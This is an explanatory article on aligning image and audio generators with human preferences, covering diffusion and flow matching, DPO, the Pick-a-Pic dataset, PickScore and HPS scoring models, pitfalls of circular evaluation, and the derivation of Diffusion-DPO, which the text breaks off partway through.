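# Aligning image and audio generators with human preferences through preference-based fine-tuning losses

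## How image and audio generators work and how preference pairs train them

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a generative model, here one that turns a written prompt into a picture, a piece of music, a sound effect or a spoken sentence. Developers show people two outputs for the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and use these choices to change what the model produces. They ask for choices because most people can choose between two pictures even if they could not define a good one. The choices, or the predictions of a network trained to imitate them, go into a loss, the number that training reduces by adjusting the generator's weights.

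Preference-based fine-tuning came from language models, and most of the research stayed there for some years. In *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024, later updated), a survey of the field, Liu, Shao and colleagues put the share of alignment studies about diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator, at 2% in July 2025. The method has since become a normal part of building an image generator. In *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues list preference losses and learned scoring models among the reasons current systems succeed.

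Generators need preference fine-tuning because they first learn by imitation. Their initial training teaches them to produce images or sounds in roughly the proportions found in their data. Data gathered from the web include many badly lit snapshots and captions that leave out half the scene, and a model that imitates them well reproduces these flaws too. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about text, arguing that a language model should know about a misconception held by half of all people without asserting it half of the time.

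Liu and colleagues see the same gap in pictures that look technically sound but miss part of a complicated prompt. For music, Herremans and Roy (2025) go further in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, arguing that imitation captures surface patterns but misses what listeners find beautiful or moving. They argue this more than they measure it, but one of their examples is fair. The caption "upbeat workout music" fits both a retro guitar solo and a techno track, and it doesn't indicate which a given listener would enjoy.

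### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training recipe on which later work builds. Take a training image x₀, a step number t between 1 and 1,000, and random noise ε of the same size as the image, and mix them:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows, so x₁ looks like the original and x₁₀₀₀ looks like static. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and, in a generator that takes prompts, the prompt c. It returns a guess ε̂ at the noise, and the loss is the squared difference between guess and truth:

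L = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

This quantity is the denoising error. Training repeatedly samples an image, a step and some noise, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error.

The network can almost never guess the noise exactly, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the network with the lowest squared error returns the average of the noise over all these possibilities. The mixing formula converts a guess at the noise into a guess at the clean image, and *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that minimizing the error on one is equivalent to minimizing the error on the other. At any given step, the two squared errors differ only by the factor (1 − aₜ)/aₜ. A preference loss built from denoising errors therefore acts on how well the model restores a liked or disliked picture from its noisy version.

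To generate an image or sound, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise the network predicts, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 such steps, but later samplers need far fewer. Most current systems use the same formulas but run the process on a compressed version of the image or sound, which a separate decoder then expands.

Preference training is harder for diffusion models because there is no practical way to calculate the exact probability that a model gives to a finished picture. Ho and colleagues could only bound this probability, and they got their best pictures by training without the weights that the bound attaches to each noise level. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, dropping the weights cut the distance between generated and real images from 13.51 to 3.17 (a Fréchet distance, explained below, where lower is better),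 while the bound itself became slightly worse, rising from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per colour value. They also found that most of the information in their models' description of an image went into details too fine for a viewer to notice. A closer statistical fit therefore doesn't always mean better pictures, even before human preferences are considered.

Flow matching is a close relative with a simpler path. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, train a network to predict the direction from noise to data. In its plainest form the method joins a noise sample and a training image with a straight line:

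xₜ = (1 − t) · ε + t · x₀

Time now runs the other way, from noise at t = 0 to data at t = 1. The velocity along the line is x₀ − ε, and the loss is again a squared error, ‖v̂(xₜ, t, c) − (x₀ − ε)‖². To generate a sample, we start from noise and follow the predicted velocity in small steps. Diffusion fits the same framework, with a particular curved path.

Many lines between noise and data cross any given point, but the network can return only one velocity there, so it learns the average of their velocities. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the simple loss is enough for this, because regression onto the individual lines has the same gradient as regression onto the average velocity, which nobody could calculate directly. Averaging makes the paths bend. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) points out that the true average field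 itself has these bends, so they would remain even with a perfect network. This is one reason a flow model usually still takes several steps to make an image.

### Sound as a sequence of tokens

Some audio generators instead work like language models. They predict a sequence of tokens, each an entry from a fixed list, and a decoder turns the tokens into sound. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk et al., 2023) introduced MusicGen, a music generator from Meta that works this way. Its codec, a network that compresses audio, takes sound at 32,000 samples per second and divides it into 50 frames per second. Four tokens describe each frame, each from its own list, or codebook, of 2,048 entries. The first token is the closest match to the frame, the second encodes the remaining error, and the third and fourth each encode the error left by the tokens before them.

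The order of the layers matters. In a test with a similar nine-layer codec, *Exploring State-Space-Model based Language Model in Music Generation* (2025) found that audio rebuilt from the coarsest layer alone kept much of its meaning, as measured by a text-matching score, but needed more layers for good sound quality.

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) calculates how many steps MusicGen needs to generate a clip. Each second of audio has 50 frames of four tokens, or 200 tokens, so a 30-second clip would take 6,000 steps at one token per step. MusicGen staggers the four token streams by one step each and predicts a token for every stream at once, so the clip takes about 1,500 steps.

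At every step the model gives a probability to each entry in the codebook, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The probability of a whole clip is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(x | c) = Σ log p(token | earlier tokens, c)

Anyone who has the model can compute this sum for any clip, including one that another model made. The original form of direct preference optimization (DPO) needs this number. Computing it with a flow-matching model requires solving the flow equation for each example, while a diffusion model provides a bound.

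### From choices to scores

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label saying which one a person preferred. Papers often call the preferred output the winner and the rejected output the loser, hence the symbols x_w and x_l. To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how choices arise, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of choosing A over B depends on the two scores as follows:

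P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 1 point more than B. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so people choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every output's score would not change any prediction. The derivation of DPO relies on this.

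The model gives each output one score for everybody, a crude simplification that matters for pictures and music. If 73 of 100 people choose A, the formula cannot distinguish a crowd in which 73 people firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B from one in which everyone wavers between the two.

The hidden scores can come from a scoring model, a network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a number. (Papers also call it a reward model.) Training it on preference pairs means making the recorded choices probable, which gives the loss

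L = −log σ(r(c, x_w) − r(c, x_l))

The loss is 0.69 when the network gives both outputs in a pair the same score. It falls to 0.31 when the preferred output scores one point higher than the other and rises to 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

### Raising the score while staying close

With scores in hand, the obvious plan is to make the generator produce outputs that score as high as possible. Taken alone this goes wrong. The scoring model is reliable only on outputs like those it learned from, and a generator free to chase the score may settle on a single high-scoring answer for each prompt. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, p_ref, usually a frozen copy of the generator from before preference training:

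maximize: average of r(c, x) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The average is over outputs x sampled from the generator p. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(x|c)/p_ref(x|c)) over the same outputs. It is zero when the two models' distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes p for diverging from p_ref.

Reinforcement learning can pursue this objective by trial and error, generating outputs, scoring them and reinforcing the good ones. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the trial and error is avoidable, because the objective has a solution that one can write down. Dividing it by −β turns it into something to minimize, the average of

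log(p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)) − r(c, x)/β

Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model and multiplies the probability of each output by an amount that grows with its score:

p_opt(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(c, x)/β) / Z(c)

The normalizing constant Z(c) is the sum of p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(c, x)/β) over every possible output for the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of p_opt, the quantity to minimize is KL(p ‖ p_opt) − log Z(c). Z(c) does not depend on p, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, only when p equals p_opt, so p_opt is the best possible generator under the objective.

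A smaller β lets the ideal generator move further from the reference model. For example, if the reference model produces two outputs equally often and one scores 1 point higher, the ideal generator produces the better one 55% of the time with β = 5 and 73% of the time with β = 1. With β = 0.1, it produces the better one about 22,000 times as often as the other.

The formula for p_opt is useless as it stands, because nobody can compute Z(c). For a 30-second MusicGen clip the sum would run over 2,048 to the power 6,000 token sequences, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the score:

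r(c, x) = β · log(p_opt(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)) + β · log Z(c)

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores. Both outputs in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both scores contain the same term β · log Z(c), and subtraction removes it. What remains is a prediction of people's choices in terms of two generators, with no separate scoring model. Replace the unknown p_opt with the generator p under training, ask it to make the recorded choices probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

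L = −log σ(β · m)

m = log(p(x_w|c) / p_ref(x_w|c)) − log(p(x_l|c) / p_ref(x_l|c))

The margin m is how much more the model has improved on the preferred output than on the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength of β · σ(−β · m). The strength is greater for pairs that the model still gets wrong. It is 0.73β at β · m = −1 and 0.27β at β · m = 1. This weighting appears to matter in practice, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without it could make their language models degenerate.

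In the loss, β determines how large the margin m must be for the model to predict a preference with a given probability. Predicting a 73% preference requires β · m = 1, so the margin must be 0.2 if β is 5 and 10 if β is 0.1. A small β therefore lets the generator move far from the reference before the loss's push to widen the margin weakens.

The derivation is exact, but training doesn't meet its assumptions. Real data usually contain each pair only once, with a single label rather than a preference percentage, so widening the margin always lowers the loss a little further. Liu and colleagues list this tendency to overfit a fixed set of pairs among DPO's weaknesses. The loss also depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the preferred output becomes less probable, provided the rejected output's probability falls more.

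### Three uses of the same pairs

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to use preference pairs. The developer discards the rejected outputs and continues training the generator to imitate the preferred ones, with the same denoising error or token loss as before. This is stable and takes little compute, but it ignores how the two outputs in a pair compare. If a picture of a six-fingered hand was preferred because the hand in the other picture had seven fingers, the generator is still trained to reproduce the six-fingered hand.

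DPO trains on both outputs in each pair, so the model also learns what to move away from. It needs a second copy of the generator in memory as the reference. In its basic form, it uses offline data, meaning pairs fixed before training starts. As the generator changes, those pairs resemble its current outputs less and less.

A more complex method is to train a scoring model for reinforcement learning. The scoring model learns from the preference pairs, then scores the outputs that the generator makes during training, so one set of human choices can supply feedback on any number of new pictures or clips. Flow-GRPO and Pref-GRPO use this method, learning from newly generated images. The developer has to generate outputs throughout training, which is slow, and has to trust the scoring model on material that no person has judged. If its scores are unreliable, the result is over-optimization, in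 which the score keeps rising while the quality people perceive stalls or drops.

Rafailov and colleagues compared all three methods on summaries of forum posts, starting from the same 6-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4 judged each summary against a human-written one. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and reinforcement learning won 57% at its best setting, while fine-tuning on preferred summaries brought no significant improvement over the starting model. These are text results from 2023 on a small model, so the four-point gap is weak evidence about which method suits an image generator. The lack of improvement from fine-tuning on preferred summaries is more informative, because all three methods used the same human choices.

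### How researchers measure the result

The most direct measure is the human win rate, the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer a model's output. A rate of 50% means no difference, and any rate is meaningful only if readers know what the model was compared with. Small tests are noisy. For example, 58 wins out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 48% to 68%. Researchers also ask listeners or viewers to rate each output separately on a scale, and report the average.

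Researchers sometimes use language models in place of human judges, with mixed success. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning, DPO's win rate was 58% with human judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, it was 54% when the instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they did not, which reversed the result.

Text-match scores are computed automatically, using CLIP for images and CLAP for audio. These networks are trained to place a picture or recording close to its own description in a shared space of numbers, and the score measures how close an output lies to its prompt. Modrzejewski and colleagues insist on reading it as a measure of adherence to the prompt. It does not measure quality, since a dull piano piece can match the prompt "slow piano piece" perfectly.

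Fréchet distances compare whole collections. A fixed network turns each real and each generated item into a list of numbers, and the method summarizes each collection by the average μ and the covariance Σ of these lists. The distance between the real collection (r) and the generated one (g) is

‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The image version goes by FID and the audio version by FAD. Lower is better, in the sense that the generated collection resembles the real one more closely. The value depends on the network and on the choice of real items, and with few samples it tends to come out too high, so figures from different papers are seldom comparable. It also rewards resemblance to the data, the very goal that preference training sets out to improve on.

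Copet and colleagues' results show how far the measures can disagree. Between the smallest MusicGen model, with 300 million parameters, and the largest, with 3.3 billion, the Fréchet distance worsened from 3.1 to 3.8 and the CLAP score stayed at 0.31. Human ratings of overall quality rose from 78.4 to 84.8 out of 100, so choosing between the two by Fréchet distance alone would have meant picking the one listeners rated lower.

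Generated speech is also evaluated by its word error rate. A speech recognizer transcribes the audio, and the rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the intended text. For example, one wrong word and one missing word in a twenty-word sentence give a rate of 10%. The rate measures how intelligible the speech is, but not how natural the voice sounds.

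Papers often also report a scoring model's output as a result. If the generator was trained against that same scoring model, a higher score is close to guaranteed and is weak evidence that its outputs are better. In such cases, Modrzejewski and colleagues ask for a separate human test on the same items.

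## Pick-a-Pic and models that predict which image people prefer

In the early 2020s, companies that ran image generators could log which pictures their users liked, but outside researchers had no large public dataset of such choices. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built one, *Pick-a-Pic*, by putting a generator on the web and recording which images users picked, with their consent.

A user of the app logs in and types a prompt, such as "A panda bear as a mad scientist", which comes from the dataset. Two pictures appear, and the user clicks the better one or declares a tie. After each choice, the app replaces the rejected picture with a new one and asks again, until the user changes the prompt. The team also piloted showing four pictures at a time, and showing two without the option of a tie. Showing two pictures and allowing ties kept users more engaged and produced more agreement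 between people.

The Pick-a-Pic paper's experiments used a version of the dataset with 583,747 training examples, from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. About one in eight examples is a tie, based on the counts in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025). A second release has 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO* (2026), and provided the training data for Diffusion-DPO, which trains an image generator directly on preference pairs.

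The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, several versions of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5). The app also varied the guidance scale, a setting that exaggerates the prompt's influence on each denoising step and tends to make pictures more vivid.

Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through social media instead of paying crowd workers, because they wanted people who cared about the result. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. The team blocked a list of unsafe phrases and capped each user at 1,000 interactions, a limit it raised over time. It also banned people who made sexual or other unsafe images, ran several copies of the app at once, or clicked implausibly fast. The team acknowledges that some unsafe prompts and images remain, and that some users may have chosen carelessly.

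The data have other kinds of noise too. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that the 4.7% of distinct prompts that occur more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the examples. A preferred picture may also have finer detail than the other but match the prompt less well, and a single label doesn't record this. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) adds that some odd-looking labels reflect sincere minority tastes, which can't be distinguished from accidental clicks when each pair has only one vote.

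The app's design also lets a picture win one round and lose the next, because the preferred picture stays on the screen. *Aligning Diffusion Models with Noise-Conditioned Perception* (2024) reports that a large share of the images in the second release are preferred in one pair and rejected in another, so their effects on a generator partly cancel. The paper treats this as noise. But the Bradley–Terry model implies roughly this weak net effect for a middling picture, so I would call such pairs inefficient more than wrong.

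### PickScore

PickScore is a scoring model that Kirstain and colleagues made by fine-tuning CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP, on these choices. The score is the inner product of CLIP's two lists of numbers, one for the prompt and one for the picture, times a learned scale T:

r(c, x) = T · (text(c) · image(x))

As in the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability q that a user picks A over B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). The loss compares q with the recorded choice p, which is 1 if the user picked A, 0 if the user picked B, and ½ for a tie:

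L = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

When one picture is clearly preferred, this loss is the usual one for scoring models. For a tie, it is zero when the two scores are equal and rises to 0.12 when they are one point apart, so the network also learns from ties to give similar scores to pictures people find equally good. Each example is weighted in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs, which keeps popular prompts from dominating. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, less than one pass through the data, and took under an hour on eight A100 processors.

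The test set has 500 examples, each with a different prompt from a different user. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's answer and half a point if either the prediction or the answer, but not both, is a tie. PickScore reached 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for human annotators, 61.1% for ImageReward (a scoring model trained on paid annotators' rankings) and 60.8% for CLIP-H without fine-tuning.

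Kirstain and colleagues put chance at 56.8% rather than 50% because the scoring awards half points. A program that always answers "tie" gets half a point on every decided pair and a full point on every tie. It would score 56.8% if about 14% of the test pairs were ties, which is close to the share in the training data.

The paper calls PickScore's result "superhuman", but the test measures how well PickScore predicts the choice of the person who wrote the prompt, not how well it judges pictures in general. That person had some picture in mind and may have described it badly. The human annotators, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, saw only the prompt and the two images. PickScore had no access to the user's intention either, but it was trained on half a million examples of such users' choices. Its lead over the annotators is also uncertain, because the gap is 2.5 points and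 a test of 500 examples has a margin of error of about four points.

Where PickScore and plain CLIP-H disagreed, PickScore often gave the higher score to the more attractive picture, sometimes even when it matched the prompt less well. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar weakness in widely used scoring models, which do poorly at counting objects, relating them to each other and matching attributes to the right object. Fine-tuning on preferences makes this worse, even when the starting network is good at such tasks. The paper's remedy is to add training pairs that have one image and two different prompts, so that the model can't choose by attractiveness. On GenEval, an automatic test of objects, counts and colours, the resulting model improved generators more than HPSv3 (described below) did, although HPSv3 had learned from six times as many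 preference pairs.

### Picking the best of a hundred

A scoring model can improve results without any change to the generator, by selecting among its outputs. Kirstain and colleagues used Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to generate 100 pictures for each of 100 prompts, combining five noise samples with 20 prompt templates. One template puts "breathtaking" before the user's words and "award-winning, professional, highly detailed" after them. PickScore then selected one picture per prompt, and annotators compared it with a picture selected some other way.

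Raters preferred PickScore's selection to a random picture from the user's unaltered prompt in 71.4% of comparisons, and to CLIP-H's selection in 71.3%. The rate was 85.1% against the selection of an aesthetics predictor, which doesn't use the prompt. It was 82.0% against a random picture from a random template, higher than against the unaltered prompt, so the flattering templates seem to have made the average picture worse. The gain came from having a hundred candidates and a reasonable way to choose among them, which takes a hundred times the computing for every picture delivered. Fine-tuning is meant to build the same improvement into the generator, so that one attempt is enough.

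The researchers also used PickScore to rank generators. On captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, its ranking of nine combinations of model and guidance scale had a correlation of 0.917 with the human ranking. The Fréchet distance had a correlation of −0.900, which means it ranked the combinations in nearly the reverse order. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that the guidance scale explains this, since people usually like the vivid pictures that high guidance produces, but those pictures look less like ordinary photographs.

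### HPSv2 and HPSv3

For their dataset, HPDv2, Wu and colleagues preferred annotators they knew something about. They hired 57 contractors, 50 as labelers and seven as checkers, none with special training in art. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images as a trial, and 61% were hired. In the training set, one person ranked each group of four images, which yields six comparisons per group. In the test set, ten people ranked each group. The two sets together contain 798,090 comparisons.

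The images came from nine generators and from COCO, but the training set uses images from only four of the generators, including DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. Many of the prompts came from a public log of user prompts, about 15% of which mentioned the artist Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts from this log as plain sentences, partly because a generator that never saw Rutkowski's name in training can't respond to it.

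Like PickScore, HPSv2 is CLIP-H fine-tuned with nearly the same loss, but on these rankings. It predicted 83.3% of the test choices. One annotator agreed with another 78.1% of the time and with the average ranking 85.0% of the time. Many of the pairs are easy, so these numbers are not directly comparable with PickScore's 70.5%. Annotators agreed on 93% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, an older and weaker model, but on only 65% of those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its predecessor 1.4.

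By 2025 the newest generator in HPDv2 was well behind the state of the art, and the dataset's only real photographs were snapshots. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) argued in *HPSv3* that a scoring model needs excellent photographs as an upper limit of quality, and images from current generators because it will have to judge them. Their dataset, HPDv3, extends HPDv2 with images from newer models such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, and with 57,759 high-quality photographs, each compared with generated images of the same scene. It also includes choices that users of Midjourney, a commercial generator, made on Discord. HPDv3 contains 1.17 million comparisons in total.

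Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except for the Midjourney choices. These annotators had first passed a test that compared their judgments with those of professional artists. Only pairs with very high agreement went into training, which reduces noise but also removes the pairs on which tastes differ.

HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and predicts a distribution for each image's score, with mean μ and spread σ, instead of a single number. It calculates the probability that a person prefers one image to another by averaging the Bradley–Terry formula over both images' distributions. A wide spread, which indicates uncertainty about an image, pulls this probability toward 50%, so doubtful labels have less effect on training. On the HPDv3 test, this improved accuracy by only 0.6 points over an ordinary ranking loss.

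### How scoring models age

The table gives the percentage of human choices that each model predicts correctly. Most of the figures come from Ma and colleagues. Those for general-purpose models and for MM-RewardBench2, a newer test, come from *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026).

| Model | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | MM-RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 58.6 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 54.7 |
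| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 76.6 | 75.1 |

PickScore and HPSv2 each beat the other on their own test set, and both do much worse on newer images. On the newest test, HPSv2's accuracy is not far above chance. HPSv3 matches Gemini on HPSv3's own test set but trails Gemini by 15 points on MM-RewardBench2.

The network matters as well as the age of the data. When Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP model under the same conditions as HPSv3, it reached only 63.5% on the HPDv3 test, slightly below the older HPSv2.

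*HPSv3++* (2026) separates the two causes better because one of its comparisons keeps the network fixed. A version of HPSv3 built on the newer Qwen3-VL predicted about 67% of human choices between pictures from Qwen-Image, a generator absent from HPSv3's training data. After further training on new pairs from Qwen-Image, it predicted 75% of choices about looks and 80% of choices about faithfulness to the prompt. Its accuracy on the HPDv3 test fell by only a point. So aging data had lowered this model's accuracy on the new generator's pictures by roughly 8 to 12 points.

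Fine-tuning a generator makes a scoring model outdated in the same way, because the generator's pictures become less like those the scoring model learned from. In one run, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for different pictures of the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which left the generator with less guidance about which of its pictures were better. The full HPSv3++ also trains on unlabeled pictures from several stages of such runs. Twelve annotators compared two copies of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts, and preferred the copy trained with HPSv3++ to the one trained with HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons.

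The old scoring models are still widely used. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained generators on PickScore and HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, while *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) lists PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, which combines several kinds of human judgment in one score. In November, *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) still evaluated its images with PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 predict human preferences better than a plain CLIP score, which can miss poor realism, or an aesthetics predictor, which can't check whether an image matches the prompt. The claim is fair, but both alternatives are weak baselines.

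Companies with their own traffic can replace the data instead. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a scoring model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where visitors compare the outputs of two anonymous models. The votes run from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. Training the scoring model on more votes improved the fine-tuned generator. A Gemini model picked its images over the original generator's in 53.7% of comparisons with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with all of them.

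### Circular evaluation

Evaluation is circular when the scoring model that guided a generator's training also judges the result. Ban and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters, on PickScore alone and on their Arena model alone. In both cases the score kept climbing while real quality soon leveled off and then fell. Even at the best point of the PickScore run, Gemini preferred the new pictures to the original model's in only 46.1% of comparisons, so reporting PickScore alone would have made the run look successful.

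Evaluation can also be circular in a less obvious way, when no scoring model guides the training. *Aligning Diffusion Models with Noise-Conditioned Perception* fine-tunes generators on Pick-a-Pic and reports win rates according to PickScore, which was trained on choices made by the same users. A high score therefore suggests that the generator has learned those users' tastes, including any quirks, but doesn't show whether other people would like the images.

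A second scoring model is a useful check only if its errors differ from the first one's, and often they don't. *Guidance Matters* (2026) tested several methods meant to improve image quality, some of which also raise the effective guidance scale. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, a method called Z-Sampling beat ordinary generation in 90% of comparisons scored by HPSv2, 84% by PickScore and 80% by ImageReward. When ordinary generation used equally strong guidance, these rates fell to 60%, 73% and 62%. All three models had given higher scores to images made with stronger guidance, so their agreement overstated the method's benefit.

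The models also share a bias toward attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 100 portraits along 40 attributes, one at a time, and measured how the scores changed. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52). The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, perhaps because its annotators were told to judge fidelity and the match with the prompt, while Pick-a-Pic users were told to "Click the image you personally prefer".

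The same researchers prompted the image generator PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate network rated the faces' attractiveness at 0.15 out of 1 before the adjustment and 0.87 after. The score rose even though the pictures matched the prompt less well. PickScore and HPSv3 would be poor choices for catching this error.

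Scoring models are also used to select data for later scoring models. Ma and colleagues chose their photographs with an aesthetics predictor. The HPSv3++ paper discarded a human label whenever both HPSv3 and a general vision-language model contradicted it. The paper calls this rule conservative, but it reduced the number of labels from about 309,000 to 212,000. The discarded third surely includes mistakes, but it may also include choices that HPSv3 had not learned to predict. The test pairs went through the same filter, so the accuracy figures for HPSv3 and HPSv3++ on them are probably somewhat inflated.

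As a precaution, researchers usually keep some scoring models out of training and use them for evaluation. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) trains on PickScore and a human preference score, among others, and evaluates with ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Evaluating with separate models catches generators that exploit a flaw in only one scoring model, but not biases that all the scoring models learned from people's choices.

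Ban and colleagues entered their final FLUX.2-dev model in Arena's blind public vote. They had trained it on a preference score combined with checks for faithfulness to the prompt and for known tricks. It received a rating of 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the original model, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons between the two. Because people cast these votes, no scoring model could inflate the result, but the Arena scoring model had been trained on earlier votes by visitors to the same site.

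## Diffusion-DPO, which trains an image generator directly on preference pairs

A generator can learn from Pick-a-Pic's choices without a scoring model if the loss uses them directly. DPO trains language models on preference pairs in this way. In 2023, Bram Wallace and colleagues, including Rafailov, adapted it to image generators in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, replaces the output probabilities in the DPO loss with denoising errors, which take a diffusion model little computation.

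The DPO loss needs log p(x|c), the log-probability of a finished output, from both the generator and the reference model. A diffusion model reaches a picture x₀ through a chain of noisy images, from pure noise x_T down to x₁, with some chance at every step. The probability of one whole chain, or path, is a simple product:

p(path|c) = p(x_T) · p(x_{T−1}|x_T, c) · … · p(x₀|x₁, c)

But countless paths end in the same picture, and the picture's probability is the sum of all their probabilities. With 1,000 steps, each path contains 1,000 noisy images, so nobody can compute that sum. Solving a differential equation for each picture would give the exact probability, but *FlowCPO* (2026) rules this out because it requires too much computation during training. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that gradients sent back through an entire sampling run can vanish or explode.

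*FlowCPO* describes Diffusion-DPO as getting around the problem by using a lower bound in place of the log-probability. That is a fair summary, but the DPO loss subtracts log-probabilities from one another, and the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on anything. The full derivation therefore works with paths instead.

### Scoring whole paths

Majumder, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Tango 2*, a paper that applies the loss to sound generation, restate the derivation. It starts by giving a score R(c, path) to the whole path. The score of a picture is then the average of R over the paths by which the generator could have reached it:

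r(c, x₀) = average of R(c, path) over paths ending in x₀

The objective is the one from ordinary DPO, except that the penalty now compares paths:

maximize: average of r(c, x₀) − β · KL(p(path|c) ‖ p_ref(path|c))

Two models can produce the same images through different denoising paths, and the new penalty counts differences in those paths as well as in the final images. It is therefore never smaller than the penalty on images alone, so the new objective is a lower bound on the old one.

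The new objective has an exact solution, with the same form as in ordinary DPO:

p_opt(path|c) = p_ref(path|c) · exp(R(c, path)/β) / Z(c)

As before, solving this for R and subtracting one picture's score from the other's removes Z(c). No approximation enters here, and with the generator under training in place of p_opt, the loss for one preference pair is

L = −log σ(β · average of [log(p(path_w|c) / p_ref(path_w|c)) − log(p(path_l|c) / p_ref(path_l|c))])

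where path_w ends in the preferred picture, path_l ends in the rejected one, and the average is over the paths the generator could have taken to them.

This loss is still impractical. The sampler runs from noise to picture, and there is no efficient way to sample only the paths that end in a given picture. The paths also depend on the weights being trained, which makes the gradients noisy. Finally, each picture's path requires hundreds of predictions from both models.

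### From paths to single steps

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the comparison of two models along a path splits into single steps. Both models start from the same pure noise, and that factor drops out:

log(p(path|c) / p_ref(path|c)) = Σ log(p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c) / p_ref(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c))

This is exact. So is rewriting the sum over T steps as T times the average over a randomly chosen step.

The average sits inside the logistic function, however, so an accurate estimate would take many steps of many paths for every pair. Jensen's inequality allows training on one random step at a time. The function −log σ is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward, and for a convex function the value at an average is never more than the average of the values:

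−log σ(average of z) ≤ average of −log σ(z)

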